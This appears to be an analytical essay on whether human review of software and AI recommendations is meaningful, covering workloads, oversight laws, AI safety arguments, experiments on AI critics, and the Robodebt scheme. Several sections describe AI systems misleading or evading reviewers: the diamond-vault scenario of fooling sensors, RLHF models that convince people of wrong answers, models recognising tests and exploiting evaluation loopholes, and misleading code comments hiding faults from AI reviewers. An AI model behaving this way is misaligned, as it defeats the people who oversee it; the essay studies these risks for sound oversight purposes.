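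Screen design can also discourage disagreement. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration cases officials should act on. In November 2024, *The Guardian* reported on documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, which show that officials have to write an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The Home Office replied that the tool only helps to prioritise work and that a caseworker considers every recommendation on its merits.

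Asking reviewers to explain why they rejected a recommendation is sensible, because it deters careless overrides and creates a record. But asking only for rejections puts reviewers who say no at a disadvantage. Suppose each explanation takes five minutes and each case otherwise takes ten. An official who rejects 12 recommendations in a day spends an hour explaining her rejections and completes six fewer cases than a colleague who accepts everything. If their manager counts completed cases, she looks like the slower worker.

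Requiring a reason for both accepting and rejecting would remove the difference, but staff would soon paste the same sentence into every acceptance. It might work better to have reviewers enter a fact found only in the file, such as the pay period on the latest payslip, before the screen offers either button. This adds perhaps half a minute, and a supervisor can check the answers.

Reviewers also need a procedure that puts their authority into effect. In the benefits office, a reviewer's objection could automatically put a refusal on hold until a named manager overrules her in writing. The manager keeps the final say but has to take responsibility for using it. This procedure helps in an organization that broadly follows its own rules. It would probably not have saved the NEH grants, because DOGE was already ignoring an act of Congress.

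### What full review costs

Managers usually accept that reviewers need time but say they can't pay for it. Suppose the benefits office's software produces 300 recommendations a day, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours of work each day. A reviewer with seven working hours can check 42, or 14 per cent, so the office would need eight reviewers to keep up.

If the office has only one reviewer and still requires her to see every case, she gets 84 seconds for each recommendation. The office can then truthfully say that a person reviews every case. If she takes the full ten minutes for each, 258 cases are left over at the end of the first day and 1,290 at the end of the week. Officials who object to universal review are right that this delay also does harm, since most of the people in the queue are waiting for money the software has correctly recommended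 paying.

A caseworker who decides a claim from scratch takes two hours, so 300 claims would take 600 hours. Reviewing every recommendation for ten minutes would take 50 hours, so the software would still save 550. An office that says it can't spare the 50 hours has usually already used up the savings, for instance by cutting caseworkers before it worked out how many reviewers it needed. The objection that review takes too long is stronger when the software does work that nobody did before. If an insurer used to pay small claims without looking at them, the software saves no labour costs that could fund a review.

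The usual alternatives are to check a random sample or to concentrate on the riskiest cases, and they serve different purposes. Suppose the day's 300 recommendations consist of 60 refusals, 12 of them wrong, and 240 payments, 6 of them wrong. A single reviewer who checks 42 cases at random will see two or three of the 18 errors. Random checking protects few people, but over several weeks it gives the office a fair estimate of how often the software is wrong.

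If she checks only refusals, she will see about eight of the 12 wrongful ones. With a second reviewer, the office can check 84 cases a day, which covers all 60 refusals and a random 24 of the payments. A reviewer will then see every wrongful refusal, though she may still miss the error in some. Over 20 working days the pair will also check 480 payments, about 12 of which will be wrong, so the office will notice if the software starts paying people who don't qualify.

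This division suits decisions where one kind of error does much more harm than the other and is harder to correct. It would suit a fraud unit less well, because the unit's expensive mistakes may be payments it should have refused.

An office that sorts cases by risk and sends reviewers only those in which the software reports low confidence will miss confident mistakes, such as a monthly wage read as a weekly one. Sorting by the consequence for the claimant avoids relying on the software's confidence, since anyone can see whether a recommendation is a refusal. Whatever rule the office uses, it should keep the random sample, because no other part of the scheme can show that the rule is wrong.

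An office that can't do even this can still act on fewer harmful recommendations. If it has time to review 42 refusals in a day, it can issue 42 that day and leave the rest undecided. This makes some people wait, and officials will dislike it, but it shows how much time the review really takes, which 84-second checks would hide.

### What the law counts as a review

Several laws treat a decision differently if a person takes part in it, so courts and regulators have to decide what counts as real participation. Their tests vary, as the table shows.

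| Rule | What it asks | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU court's SCHUFA ruling, 2023 | Does the decision-maker "draw strongly" on an automated score? | Organizations that produce or use such scores under EU data protection law |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Does the system's design let a person understand, question, override and stop it? | High-risk AI systems, including many in public benefits |
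| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Was there "meaningful human involvement" in the decision? | Organizations that make significant decisions about people with personal data |
| California privacy regulations, 2025 | Can the person interpret the output, does she analyse it with other relevant information, and can she change the decision? | Larger businesses, but not government offices |

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. When a rejected loan applicant asked for details of their score, SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision because the bank had. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. A German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse in almost every case. The judges held that producing the score in that situation is itself an automated decision, subject to the legal restrictions on such decisions.

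This test depends on results, not job titles, so adding a person who always agrees doesn't avoid it. On the facts McMahon found, McDonald's signature would not have helped DOGE under such a rule. But a reviewer may also agree often because the score is good and the reviewer knows it. The ruling gives little guidance on how an honest bank could show that this is the reason.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*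 (2026) reports that an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Benefits software is in the earlier group.

The British act loosened restrictions on automated decisions. An organization may now make more of them, provided it tells people, lets them contest the result, and arranges for a human to step in if they ask. The act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. Under the act, one factor is how far the decision depends on profiling, and ministers can add detail later.

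California's regulations are the most specific about what the reviewer has to do. A business can say a person made the decision only if that person knows how to read the output, examines it alongside other relevant information, and has the power to change the result. A doctor who signs 50 denials at once has the power to change them but hasn't examined anything, so her signature would fail this test. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the main duties.

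A separate California law for health insurers, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed professional, not an algorithm, to decide whether care is medically necessary. That requirement alone could allow a repeat of the Cigna case, where licensed doctors also signed the denials. The law's value depends on whether regulators also ask what the doctor read before deciding.

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review or forbids employers from penalising reviewers who disagree. The "support" in Article 26 could include time, and a court might reasonably decide that involvement lasting 1.2 seconds isn't meaningful. Still, a company could meet most of these tests on paper and keep a target like the one STAT described. An investigator would learn more from the reviewers' workload figures and performance targets than from the written oversight policy.

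### Does a duty to review make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks such duties can do active harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, citing laboratory and field evidence that people defer to algorithms and override them poorly. He also argues that the policies legitimise faulty tools, because a promise of human review reassures the public and lets an agency adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise have defended. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

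Green would keep people in these decisions but shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned form of review works. The public could then examine the agency's case and reject it.

The NEH case supports his second criticism. The government used McDonald's signature to claim that the proper official had decided, and used ChatGPT to claim that the offending classifications weren't its own. McDonald's formal role gave the government a way to deflect responsibility. If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's doctors served a similar purpose, because their signatures made a software match count as a medical judgement.

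But the same case shows that a duty to review can help the people affected even when the review itself fails. Because Congress had named a responsible person, McMahon could compare what the law required with what he had done, and the gap became one of her grounds for striking down the cancellations. If the law had allowed software to end grants without anyone's approval, the grant holders would have lost that argument, although they could still have relied on the Constitution. The duty helps only if the people affected can get into court and obtain the records, which is a big condition. In this case the government first produced 27 documents and called them the full record, then produced about 3,700 more only after a court order.

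Another reply is that some reviewers do resist bad advice, as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did. Green's first criticism fairly describes many reviews, but the evidence for it comes largely from people who lacked at least one of the four conditions. It doesn't show whether a reviewer who had all four would do better, and few agencies have collected the data needed to find out.

His own remedy has weaknesses too. Public approval can legitimise a faulty plan just as a reviewer's signature can. Boston's school committee unanimously approved the new start times about two weeks before the district had to withdraw them. And if an agency must prove its case for an algorithm before using it, people will remain subject to its staff's current practices until then, even though the agency has never had to prove the case for those.

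The demand for evidence about the review itself seems the hardest part of Green's proposal to argue with. An agency that tells the public "a person checks every decision" could publish how many cases each reviewer checks in a day, how often she disagrees with the AI, how often her disagreement stands, and how many planted errors she finds. Readers could use the first figure to work out whether she has ten minutes or 84 seconds for each case.

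Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, draws a stricter rule from the NEH ruling. He argues that agencies should use language models only to the extent that accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the output, and that a model may be unsuitable for a task if checking its output is not feasible. Checking was feasible for the grants. Reading an application for half an hour would have shown what the project was about, so reading all 1,477 on DOGE's cancellation lists would have taken about 740 hours. The NEH's own staff could have done that in a few weeks.

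## Recommendations that a reviewer cannot check

Half an hour of reading would have been enough to judge a humanities grant, but a reviewer can't judge some recommendations by reading, however long she takes. The material she sees may leave out the fact that matters, the chain of consequences may be too long or complicated to trace, or the software may have chosen the plan because it looks good to reviewers like her.

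Four arguments from the AI safety literature, published between 2007 and 2021, explain how this could happen. They mostly concern machines far more powerful than an office's planning software, so their premises need testing before an office relies on them.

### A wish and a regret button

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines a mindless device, the Outcome Pump, that makes some futures more likely than others according to a formula. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, wants to save his mother, who is trapped in a burning building, so he enters a formula that favours futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, concludes that no wish is safe unless whatever grants it shares all the values behind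 the wish.

The pump also has an emergency button for regret, and it makes any future in which the owner presses that button extremely unlikely. The button resembles human review, but it doesn't protect the owner when a burning beam kills him before he can reach it. The formula rates that future as highly as one in which he has no complaint. An office creates a mild version of the same problem if it scores plans by how rarely staff object, because a bad plan can score as well as an acceptable one if nobody understands it well enough to object.

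The argument depends on two assumptions. The first, that people value many things a short formula leaves out, is hard to dispute. The second is that the search is strong enough to reach outcomes the owner would never consider. Suppose a firefighter has a 10 per cent chance of carrying the mother out, and an explosion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of throwing her out. If the pump only discards 99 in every 100 futures in which she stays inside, the chance of a rescue rises to about 92 per cent, and an explosion remains very unlikely. If the pump favours distance so strongly that an explosion becomes a million times more likely relative to a rescue, the chance of an explosion rises to about 99 per cent. A weak search for ways to meet a vague goal can therefore be fairly safe when the likely ways of meeting it are good ones.

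The remaining premise is that the device follows the formula and nothing else. Language models seem to weaken this premise, since they can predict that people would object to an explosion. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying that the essay was always about how much a machine would have to value, not what it can predict or understand. The difference matters in practice, since in tests by Shayegani and colleagues, o4-mini named a safer file setting and then used the insecure one.

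### A system that only advises

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that AI safety researchers were neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but leaves the user to drive.

*Tools versus agents* gives his definitions, in which both tools and agents calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out that action. A tool instead summarises its calculation for a person, including the action's likely intermediate effects and other high-scoring actions. If someone asks how to prevent human suffering and the highest-scoring plan is to kill everyone, they can read the summary, reject that plan and look at the plan to cure all diseases.

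Yudkowsky replied that this moves the difficulty into the summary. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a system recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm how the protein will fold by reading the sequence. Requiring an understandable explanation also raises the question of how the system scores explanations. A system that scores them by the results of people's decisions may favour a false one that leads to a high-scoring decision.

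Karnofsky's proposal works only if the summary is true, covers whatever the reader would object to, and is simple enough for her to follow. A route on a map usually meets these conditions. The plan to close 400 benefit claims fails the second. A summary could truthfully report a smaller backlog without mentioning the 250 eligible people, because their income isn't part of the quantity the system maximises. His requirement to list alternatives would help, because a director who also saw a slower plan for deciding the claims would at least ask how the two differed.

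The proposal also assumes that people will keep making the final decision. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software acts without human approval. A car's stability control activates automatically, and trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to approve them. An office that approves nearly every recommendation has an obvious reason to remove the approval step.

Advice is still safer than action when a person can understand it and has time to refuse. Yudkowsky's reply shows that a system that only advises can be dangerous, but not that it is as dangerous as one that acts.

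### What people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a slower kind of failure, in which machine learning makes people much better at achieving what they can measure, and less measurable aims lose out. He contrasts persuading someone with helping them work out what is true, and reducing reported crime with preventing crime. The gap between what people measure and what they want may start small and grow as systems improve, until society pursues goals that nobody would have chosen.

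*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* sets out the premises of this argument: measurable goals are easier to optimise than others, the difference is much larger for machine learning than for people and institutions, and the optimisation continues after the measure stops tracking the aim. The critique expresses doubt that all this is likely enough to worry about, but doesn't present its objections as decisive.

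The benefits office illustrates the first and last premises. The second is less certain, because human institutions already pursue numerical targets, and a language model can take account of kindness or fairness in ways that an older scoring formula could not. But developers often train such models on people's approval of their answers, which is also measurable, and people can approve of answers that are false.

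Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments that the middle of the story is unstable. If AI systems are fairly well aligned with what people want, people will use them to improve later systems and undo the damage. If people have lost the power to undo it, the result will be much worse than a slow decline. Christiano had already written in the same discussion that, in his median outcome, people align AI with their intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe, so his story isn't a forecast of what will probably happen.

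Even a minor recommendation in an office can be hard for a reviewer to check. Suppose software recommends a longer complaint form, and monthly complaints fall from 200 to 120. A reviewer who judges the office by its number of complaints will see a 40 per cent improvement. To learn whether service improved, she would have to ask people who had complaints but did not fill in the form.

### The diamond in the vault

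In that example, the reviewer can talk to claimants instead of relying on the figures. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers what happens when every source she relies on can be made to give false information.

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls a large array of machinery that no person fully understands. It works in four steps:

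1. It considers many possible sequences of actions.
2. It predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one.
3. It estimates how people would rate that predicted video.
4. It carries out the sequence with the best rating.

People like videos in which the diamond is on its pedestal. Stopping the thief produces such a video, but so does replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. A careful reviewer who watches the whole video will approve all three.

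More cameras would help protect the diamond, and Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors. But they think it would be dangerous to rely on adding more sensors, because a more capable system guarding the diamond might find plans that fool all of them.

They would prefer to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. The system must in some sense represent the tampering to predict what a tampered camera will show, but it is hard to train it to report what it represents. People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would do well on those: one that translates the system's information into human terms, and one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answer in every case that people judge correctly, but they disagree when the video would fool people, which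 is when the answer matters.

Mistakes in the training answers make this worse. Suppose staff answer 1,000 training questions and get 10 wrong. A truthful reporter matches 990 of their answers, while one that predicts what staff believe matches all 1,000. Training would then favour the reporter that repeats human mistakes.

The argument assumes that the system searches for plans people will rate highly, that it can find plans that fool them, and that training doesn't happen to produce an honest reporter. It is a deliberate worst-case analysis, so it only needs to show that this failure is possible. In the comments on his 2019 article, Christiano wrote that most plausible ways to corrupt a sensor would involve earlier stages with signs that a weaker AI could recognise. For ordinary planning software, the chance of an elaborate deception is probably very small.

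Software can also make an office's evidence misleading without elaborate deception. Suppose a plan moves claims with a missing document to a new status called "awaiting applicant", which the dashboard leaves out. The backlog shown on the dashboard falls, and the director relies on the dashboard as the vault's owner relies on the camera.

One proposed defence is to keep some evidence that is not used to choose the plan. The benefits office could telephone 30 random claimants each month and never include their answers in the software's objective. If the dashboard improves while more claimants report having no income, someone should investigate. The defence weakens if managers reject plans until the telephone results look good, because those results then become another target.

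### When approval becomes the target

Human approval can shape a system's output even if the system is not trying to deceive anyone. Suppose software produces 100 plans, 20 of them harmful, and a reviewer would spot the fault in 18 of the harmful ones. If the software learns to predict which plans she will approve, it will offer her only the other 82, two of which are harmful. Those two may well rank at the top if hiding the harm makes a plan look better. She could then approve a harmful plan in her first review, even though she catches 90 per cent of the harmful plans in an ordinary sample.

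*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that found a similar effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers compared models before and after this training on questions about long texts and on programming problems, giving people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

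Those models are now old, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors. But nobody told the models to mislead anyone, and the training rewarded only approval. The experiment supports the central premise of the vault argument on a small scale.

The pursuit of approval can shape explanations too. Lumbroso's *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) distinguishes language that helps a listener understand from language that gets the listener to act, and warns about explanations that sound like the former but serve only to win approval. It cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that people were better at telling a language model's right answers from its wrong ones when they had a source to check or an inconsistency to notice.

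Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. A reviewer therefore shouldn't treat feeling convinced as evidence that a plan is good. She would learn more by looking for a fact that contradicts it. The finding doesn't show how easily a model could persuade a caseworker to make a bad decision, since she has a file to check and usually no reason to debate with the model.

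### Hazards outside the question

A recommendation can also be accurate and complete for the question asked, yet leave out something dangerous in the same file.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested AI models with 64 invented descriptions of chest scans. Each mentioned a lung nodule (a small growth) and a separate life-threatening problem, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, the four models in the main test reported the life-threatening problem almost every time. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the life-threatening problem in 8 per cent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 per cent.

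The models completed the nodule assessment in 91 per cent of cases. A reviewer who received only that assessment might find every sentence correct and never learn about the collapsed lung. This omission differs from automation bias because even a careful reading of the assessment would not reveal it.

Shin accepts the objection that the models were doing what they were asked, and points out that a narrow question can have the same effect on people. He cites a case in which eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked to rule out melanoma. Still, a good doctor asked about a nodule would mention a collapsed lung, and patients would expect it.

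Bigger models weren't reliably better. In a follow-up with 24 of the scenarios, GPT-5 never mentioned the danger when asked about the nodule, although only nine pairs of answers were usable for that comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 usually mentioned it, and did so in 96 per cent of cases even when the instruction forbade reporting any other finding and called doing so a failure. So the problem is not inevitable, and a newer model may well have less of it.

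A hospital can't use these figures to estimate how often its own system will miss something. The scans were short texts assembled from templates, and two language models judged the answers, which the author only spot-checked. The effect was also weaker in a parallel test with driving hazards, which were more conspicuous.

An office can run the same comparison on its own files by asking the software its usual narrow question, then asking separately what else in the file could seriously affect the claimant. If the second answer often contains something important that the first left out, reviewers should see both. This takes one extra request per file, but it can't reveal a fact that nobody recorded.

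### Is checking easier than producing?

People who are more optimistic about review rightly point out that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone can test a 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube by making the moves. A caseworker can confirm in seconds that a payslip is monthly, even if the software searched a thousand files to find it.

How hard a recommendation is to check depends on what the reviewer has to confirm. Anyone can check that a sequence of moves solves a Rubik's Cube by making the moves, but it took about 30 years to show that 20 moves are enough for every position and that some positions need all 20. Similarly, a planner can confirm that a bus timetable includes every school much more easily than she can confirm that no better timetable exists or that families will cope with it.

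Subtle security faults in software are hard to find, even when the reviewer has the whole program and can run it. In a preliminary study reported in *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave a language model 30 pairs of functions, which are small pieces of a program. Each pair had one version with a security fault and one with the fault corrected. The model judged both versions correctly in only 10 pairs. A human expert might do better, but the faults had presumably escaped the people who first wrote and reviewed the code.

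The amount of code matters too. Lumbroso reports that the bottleneck in software development is moving from writing code to supervising the systems that write it. He notes that several coding agents still ask a person to approve commands she can't realistically assess in the time available.

Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines of code a day and careful review takes an hour for every 200 lines, so the team needs five hours of review a day. If AI tools increase its output to 8,000 lines, it needs 40 hours. A team that keeps spending five hours must either leave seven-eighths of the code unread or read eight times as fast. Reviewing the code may still take much less time than writing it by hand, but the team now has more to review in total, and some of the extra code may not be worth reviewing or using.

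### A second AI as critic

If people can't read everything an AI system produces, a second system can check its work. Shin tested a simple version of this. GPT-4o mini assessed the nodule in 24 scenarios and never mentioned the dangerous problem. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each assessment and the original description, and told it to flag any critical finding the assessment had left out. It found all 24 omissions.

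The open instruction probably mattered at least as much as the choice of model, since the same Claude model had missed about half of these dangers when asked only about the nodule. The critic also had the advantage of seeing the full description, which an office loses if it shows its critic only the finished recommendation.

The critic found the hidden danger in all 24 scenarios that had one, which is impressive but consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 12 per cent. It also raised three false alerts on 24 matched scenarios with no hidden danger. If that rate held for 1,000 reports, 10 of which omitted a real danger, the reviewer would receive about 134 alerts, only 10 of them real. Reading that many alerts might be worthwhile to catch collapsed lungs but not spelling mistakes. In either case, the office would have to give her time to read them, or she would soon learn to dismiss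 them.

A critic may also share the first system's faults. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and a critic catches 80 per cent of errors. If the critic's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, 20 errors remain. But if 60 of the errors come from a misreading that both systems share, the critic misses all 60 and catches 32 of the other 40, so 68 remain.

Liu and Gao found that language models from four companies, when asked to look for security faults in code, were swayed more by false assurances than by false alarms. The models received notes supposedly produced by a code-analysis program. Some were false assurances, which described a missing safety check as present, and others were false alarms, which described a present check as missing. Across eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits, false assurances reduced the detection of real faults by up to 19 percentage points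 compared with true notes, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The models tended to look for the check when told it was missing, but to believe the note when told it was there.

The size of the effect varied between models, and the study covered only isolated functions in two programming languages. But it suggests that buying the critic from a different supplier won't necessarily remove a shared weakness. It also suggests that including the words "eligibility already verified" in a recommendation may discourage reviewers from checking eligibility, even though that is the check it most needs.

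People can exploit the same tendency. Liu and Gao describe research by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real faults from AI reviewers. They also cite a benchmark of 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models, so the danger seems to depend on the attack and the system.

An office should therefore test a critic on mistakes that the first system made and that people discovered without the critic, such as through appeals. Errors invented by staff may be easier for the critic to catch, because they aren't necessarily the kind that both systems tend to miss.

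### Splitting a plan into parts

Another reply is that nobody needs to understand a large plan all at once. Reviewers can divide it into claims small enough to check.

Liu and Gao provide some evidence for this. Telling models to treat the notes as unverified claims worked well at first but failed on new data. The researchers then had a model check each note against the code in a separate request and, before it gave its verdict, showed it the notes it had refuted. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes gave false assurances and did no harm when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

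Their preliminary study shows how the method can fail. When the model received the analysis program's findings as a checklist, the number of correctly judged pairs fell from 10 out of 30 to five or six. After working through the list, the model declared more functions safe. Its individual statements about the code were almost always right, but it went wrong in what it left out and in its overall judgement. Thirty pairs are too few for precise figures, but a reviewer with a checklist could easily make the same mistakes.

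Changes that are harmless alone can also do damage together. Suppose a plan for the benefits office would cut the time claimants have to answer a letter from 28 days to 14, and would also have letters printed only once a week to save money. The reviewer of the first change assumes that letters go out the same day, and the reviewer of the second assumes that claimants still have 28 days. If a letter waits seven days for printing and spends three in the post, the claimant has four days left to find a payslip. Both reviewers did their jobs, but the office also needed a third person to check the whole process, from printing the letter to receiving the claimant's reply.

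A plan that depends on a long chain of predictions is also hard to review. If it works only when 20 predictions are all right, and each has an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, it has about a 54 per cent chance of working. A reviewer could reasonably accept each prediction and still be wrong to expect the plan to work.

### Trying a plan or refusing it

Lumbroso proposes a useful rule: every important choice should come with the condition under which it would have gone differently. For example, a system that recommends closing a claim might state that the office never received a document, and that the claim would stay open if the office had received the document and lost it. A caseworker can then look for a record of the document's arrival. Lumbroso's supporting examples come from his own projects and have no comparison group, so we don't know how much the rule improves decisions.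 A system could also invent a condition, but even that would give a reviewer something to test.

Several signs suggest that approval on reading isn't enough:

- Nobody can name a fact that would lead them to reject the recommendation.
- The evidence that a plan will work comes from a figure that the plan itself can change, as with the claims moved to a new status.
- Reviewers can check the parts but can't predict how they will work together.
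- The plan scores far better than anything staff have tried, and nobody can explain why. Selection error is one possible reason.
- The recommendation depends on how people will react, and the office has never seen them react to anything similar.

A trial makes sense if any harm would show up soon, affect few people and be easy to fix. The office might send 50 letters under the new printing schedule and ask recipients how many days they had to reply. A laboratory can make a sample of the cancer protein and test it without following the reasoning behind the DNA sequence. The measure of success should come from outside the plan. For example, the vault's owner would do better to examine the diamond than to watch another video.

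A trial provides weaker evidence about a system that can recognise when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This hardly matters for a fixed timetable, which stays the same whether or not it is being tested. For a system that keeps producing new recommendations, the trial should use ordinary files and instructions, and reviewers should keep checking even after a good result.

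The office should refuse a plan, at least in its current form, if a trial can't reveal the harm in time or the harm would be permanent. If the present arrangements are also hurting people, refusal lets that harm continue, so it makes sense to look for a smaller version that the office can test. Suppose software recommends scanning all paper files and destroying the originals to save on storage. A month's trial would show whether the scanner works, but not which illegible page will matter in an appeal three years later. The office could approve the scanning and keep the paper until the time for appeals has passed.

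## Finding and undoing harm after adoption

An office that keeps its paper files can still correct a mistake, but only if somebody discovers it. That can be difficult because acting on a recommendation often removes the evidence that would show it was wrong.

### Why harm stays hidden

Managers tend to look first at the figure the software was supposed to improve, and it usually has improved. The benefits office's backlog, for example, did fall after it closed 400 claims.

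An office also often learns how a case turned out only if it decided the case a certain way. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. A judge who jails a defendant before trial, for example, never learns whether the defendant would have come to court. Suppose the benefits office's software recommends paying 800 of 1,000 claims and refusing the other 200. The office follows every recommendation, audits the payments, and finds that 16 went to people who didn't qualify. It reports an error rate of 2 per cent. But it doesn't learn whether the 200 refusals were correct, because there are no payments to audit. If 60 of those people were eligible, the software was wrong on 76 of the 1,000 claims, or 7.6 per cent, nearly four times the reported rate.

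Decisions can also produce data that later seem to confirm them, which is called a *feedback loop*. Suppose that in both the north and the south of a city, one restaurant in five breaks the hygiene rules. In the first year, inspectors visit 50 restaurants in each district and, by chance, find 12 breaking the rules in the north and 8 in the south. The table shows what they can expect to find the next year under two ways of allocating 100 inspections.

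| Rule | Inspections, north and south | Faults found, north and south |
|---|---|---|
| First year: equal shares | 50 and 50 | 12 and 8 |
| Next year: in proportion to faults found | 60 and 40 | 12 and 8 |
| Next year: 80 to the district with more faults | 80 and 20 | 16 and 4 |

Under the proportional rule, a difference that arose by luck in one year persists. Under the stronger rule, the city soon records four times as many faults in the north as in the south. The city would also be slow to notice if the south got worse, because the south would move to the top of the list only if more than 80 per cent of its restaurants broke the rules.

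Dividing faults by inspections reveals the loop because the rate is 20 per cent in both districts. But this works only while inspectors still visit both districts and choose restaurants the same way in each, so the city should keep some inspections random. MITRE's *Turning Lemons into Reflux* describes the same loop in predictive policing, where sending more officers to an area leads to more crime reports, and the software then sends even more officers there. The paper doesn't measure the size of the effect.

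Some faults are visible only when somebody adds up many decisions. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes voice recognition software that checked for cheating in an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom. Over three years it flagged 97 per cent of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree to invalidate a result, yet staff invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. A manager with a monthly total would have known how high the flag rate was, which a reviewer listening to one recording might not have known.

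### Robodebt

In May 2015 the Australian government adopted a package of welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from recovering overpaid benefits, through a scheme that became known as Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's extract from the official inquiry's report, explains how the scheme worked.

The scheme used fixed rules, not machine learning. It compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If someone didn't explain a difference, it spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. But the law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

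Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then has no income and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. She is entitled to all A$6,500 she receives. Averaging treats her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, which would cut her benefit to A$50 a fortnight, so the system calculates a debt of A$5,850. The scheme also added a 10 per cent penalty to many debts. Austaxpolicy points out that averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

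The savings forecast had a selective labels problem. Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain an overpayment. The new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The inquiry thought the earlier reviews had probably found most of the money, so their results were a poor guide to the remaining files.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records a long series of warnings:

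- In 2014 the department that would run the scheme compared averaged debts with manual calculations, and just over 95 per cent differed. Lawyers in another department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law.
- In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of people didn't respond. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department but didn't send it.
- In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors that the process missed information needed to calculate debts properly.
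- In December 2016 the press and welfare groups began reporting plainly wrong debts.
- On 8 March 2017 a tribunal decided that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt.
- In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the same opinion in a draft that nobody acted on.

Meanwhile, the scheme produced figures that seemed to support it. The department said that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20 per cent an error rate. Neither figure shows how many debts were real, because when someone didn't reply, the system raised a debt based on averaged income, and that debt counted towards the 80 per cent.

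Successful appeals didn't expose the fault either. The department recalculated the individual debts but kept using the rule, and it didn't appeal against the March 2017 decision. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other people with averaged debts couldn't easily learn about them.

The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone on 19 November 2019, after two court challenges and an opinion from its most senior legal adviser. That was more than three years after the full launch and 32 months after the tribunal's decision. The scheme closed in June 2020. The inquiry concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed it in early 2017.

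Better monitoring would probably not have been enough, because senior officials already had much of the evidence. The inquiry found that some of them misled the Cabinet and withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. The harm was only partly unintended, because officials continued after they had good reason to know about it.

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. A statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, presumably because that figure includes people who never paid the debts.

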